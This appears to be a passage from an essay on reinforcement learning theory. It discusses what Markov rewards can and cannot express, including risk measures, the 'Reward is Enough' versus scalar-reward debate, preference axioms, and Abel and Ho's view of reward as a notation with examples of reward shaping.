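With a larger state, a reward can at least make the best policy optimal if a mixture of policies never scores higher than the best policy in it, as under a variance penalty or CVaR. Some policy that chooses deterministically after each history is then best, and a reward on histories can make that policy optimal. If mixtures can score higher, the best policy may have to be random, as when a designer wants two outcomes to be equally common. A reward cannot single out such a policy, because any reward that makes a random policy optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal.

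There is often a practical way around this. A publisher who wants half of a model's stories to end happily could add a tally of past endings to the state and penalise any imbalance. All the stories then form one long run, and the balance is a property of that run. This changes the goal slightly, because the model might alternate happy and sad endings, which readers could learn to predict. But many quotas are about actual counts rather than probabilities, so the revised goal may be closer to what the publisher wanted.

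### What a larger state costs

Storing the whole history is possible only in principle. The QR-Max experiments used 39 tries of each action in each state. At that rate, learning the vacuum's original environment takes 156 tries, while treating each of its roughly one million 20-step histories as a separate state would take over 80 million.

A short summary of the history avoids most of this problem, but someone has to find one. The agent also has to detect events correctly, because the reward is Markov only when the summary is correct.

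A reward on complete histories requires no knowledge of the environment, because it uses only what happened. Some of the smaller repairs do require such knowledge, since the right target for a variance penalty or CVaR depends on which returns the agent can achieve.

### Whether a single number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about what goals are rather than what could produce intelligence. Silver and his colleagues write that a reward that is a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They acknowledge methods with several rewards or special treatment of risk, but regard them as solutions to particular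 cases and prefer one general objective.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that several rewards are necessary, particularly for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence.

The theorems support part of each position. A Markov reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and Skalse and Abate show that it can represent no other rule for combining several rewards. It can represent a trade-off over time if every objective has the same discount factor. Otherwise, the weights must change with the history. A cautious utility function also generally needs a record of past reward. So two of the three examples in *Reward is Enough* may need a larger state. This isn't a serious problem for the paper's position. *Reward is Enough* describes the reward as a special observation that the agent receives, so a program outside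 the agent could keep the necessary records. The agent would still need enough memory of its own to act well.

Even with a larger state, a single reward can't express rules such as maximin over expected returns. That is a limitation for a designer who wants a guarantee for the worst-off objective. It doesn't refute the claim about intelligence, though, since an agent might develop general abilities by maximising a reward that captures only part of what its designer wants. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case about alignment, where the missing part matters. Separate rewards also let a designer see how the agent does on each objective and change the trade-off without working out what went into the total, a practical advantage that the theorems don't address.

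### Whether the excluded goals are reasonable

Another way to defend a single reward is to deny that the excluded goals are sensible. Suppose a designer ranks all distributions over an environment's finitely many possible trajectories. If no function of trajectories reproduces the ranking, the ranking must violate independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues admit that this may leave little reason to use anything more expressive than such a function.

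Bowling and colleagues defend the independence axiom with an example. If someone gets chocolate when a coin lands tails either way, it is hard to see why the chocolate should change whether they prefer an apple or a banana on heads. They also set aside the evidence that people often violate such axioms, because a person can have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly.

When a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply choosing either patient. The mixture then ranks above both of its parts, which violates independence. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the second patient getting the dose after a fair toss is a different outcome from the same patient getting it because the doctor chose them. If the history records the toss, a reward function can give extra reward for holding it, and independence holds again.

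I think that reply works for the hospital, where the toss is a visible event that people care about, but it is less convincing as a general defence. If a designer can keep adding details to the outcomes until the axioms hold, the axioms no longer rule anything out, and the claim that every reasonable goal satisfies them becomes trivial. The reply also doesn't help someone who cares only about how often something happens. Whether a goal should satisfy continuity depends largely on the case, as with constraints. A strict priority for safety is a sensible rule for choosing between two plans, but taken literally it would require giving up any amount of useful work to avoid the smallest increase in risk.

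All 17 formalisms also assume that the designer can compare every pair of policies. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable, such as justice and mercy. Having no view on such a trade-off is different from being indifferent, but every formalism would have to represent it as either a preference or a tie.

### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho instead separate the form of a goal from its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards combine into values, values describe a preference between policies, and that preference is what the reward means. Two reward functions with very different numbers can therefore mean the same thing, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

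On this view, reward shaping rewrites a goal while preserving the behaviour it calls for. One example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and sets a daily goal of beating the previous day's time. If improvements earn a bonus and setbacks carry no penalty, the best strategy is to slow down and speed up again, over and over. Penalising setbacks by the same amount removes this incentive. The bonus and penalty then have the form that shaping needs to preserve the intended behaviour.

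Besides expressive power, Abel and Ho ask whether a notation allows efficient planning, helps an agent generalise, and makes goals easy to combine. Combining goals can produce different behaviour from combining the behaviours learned for each goal. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes may take it straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, whereas combining the goals first gives a route that collects all three. Some researchers have developed an algebra that applies "and", "or" and "not" directly to goals expressed as rewards.

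Abel and Ho list eleven notations for goals, with the advantages and expressive power of each. Ordinary rewards support dynamic programming, which computes values step by step from the Bellman equation. Lexicographic rewards express more but don't support it. Abel and Ho mark the computational properties as unknown for goals that only require an outcome to be good enough.

Their list simplifies in places. It describes average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but Subramani and colleagues show that each can express rankings that the other can't. It also lists constrained objectives as supporting dynamic programming, although the best policy under constraints can depend on where the agent starts.

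Two notations with the same meaning can still differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" may call for nearly the same behaviour, but planning is easier when it starts from a dish to cook than from a long list of restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho suspect that reinforcement learning adopted its usual way of adding up rewards largely because it makes values easy to compute. They suggest that researchers could instead start from the preferences, then ask how briefly a notation can describe them and how much computation it takes to act on them.
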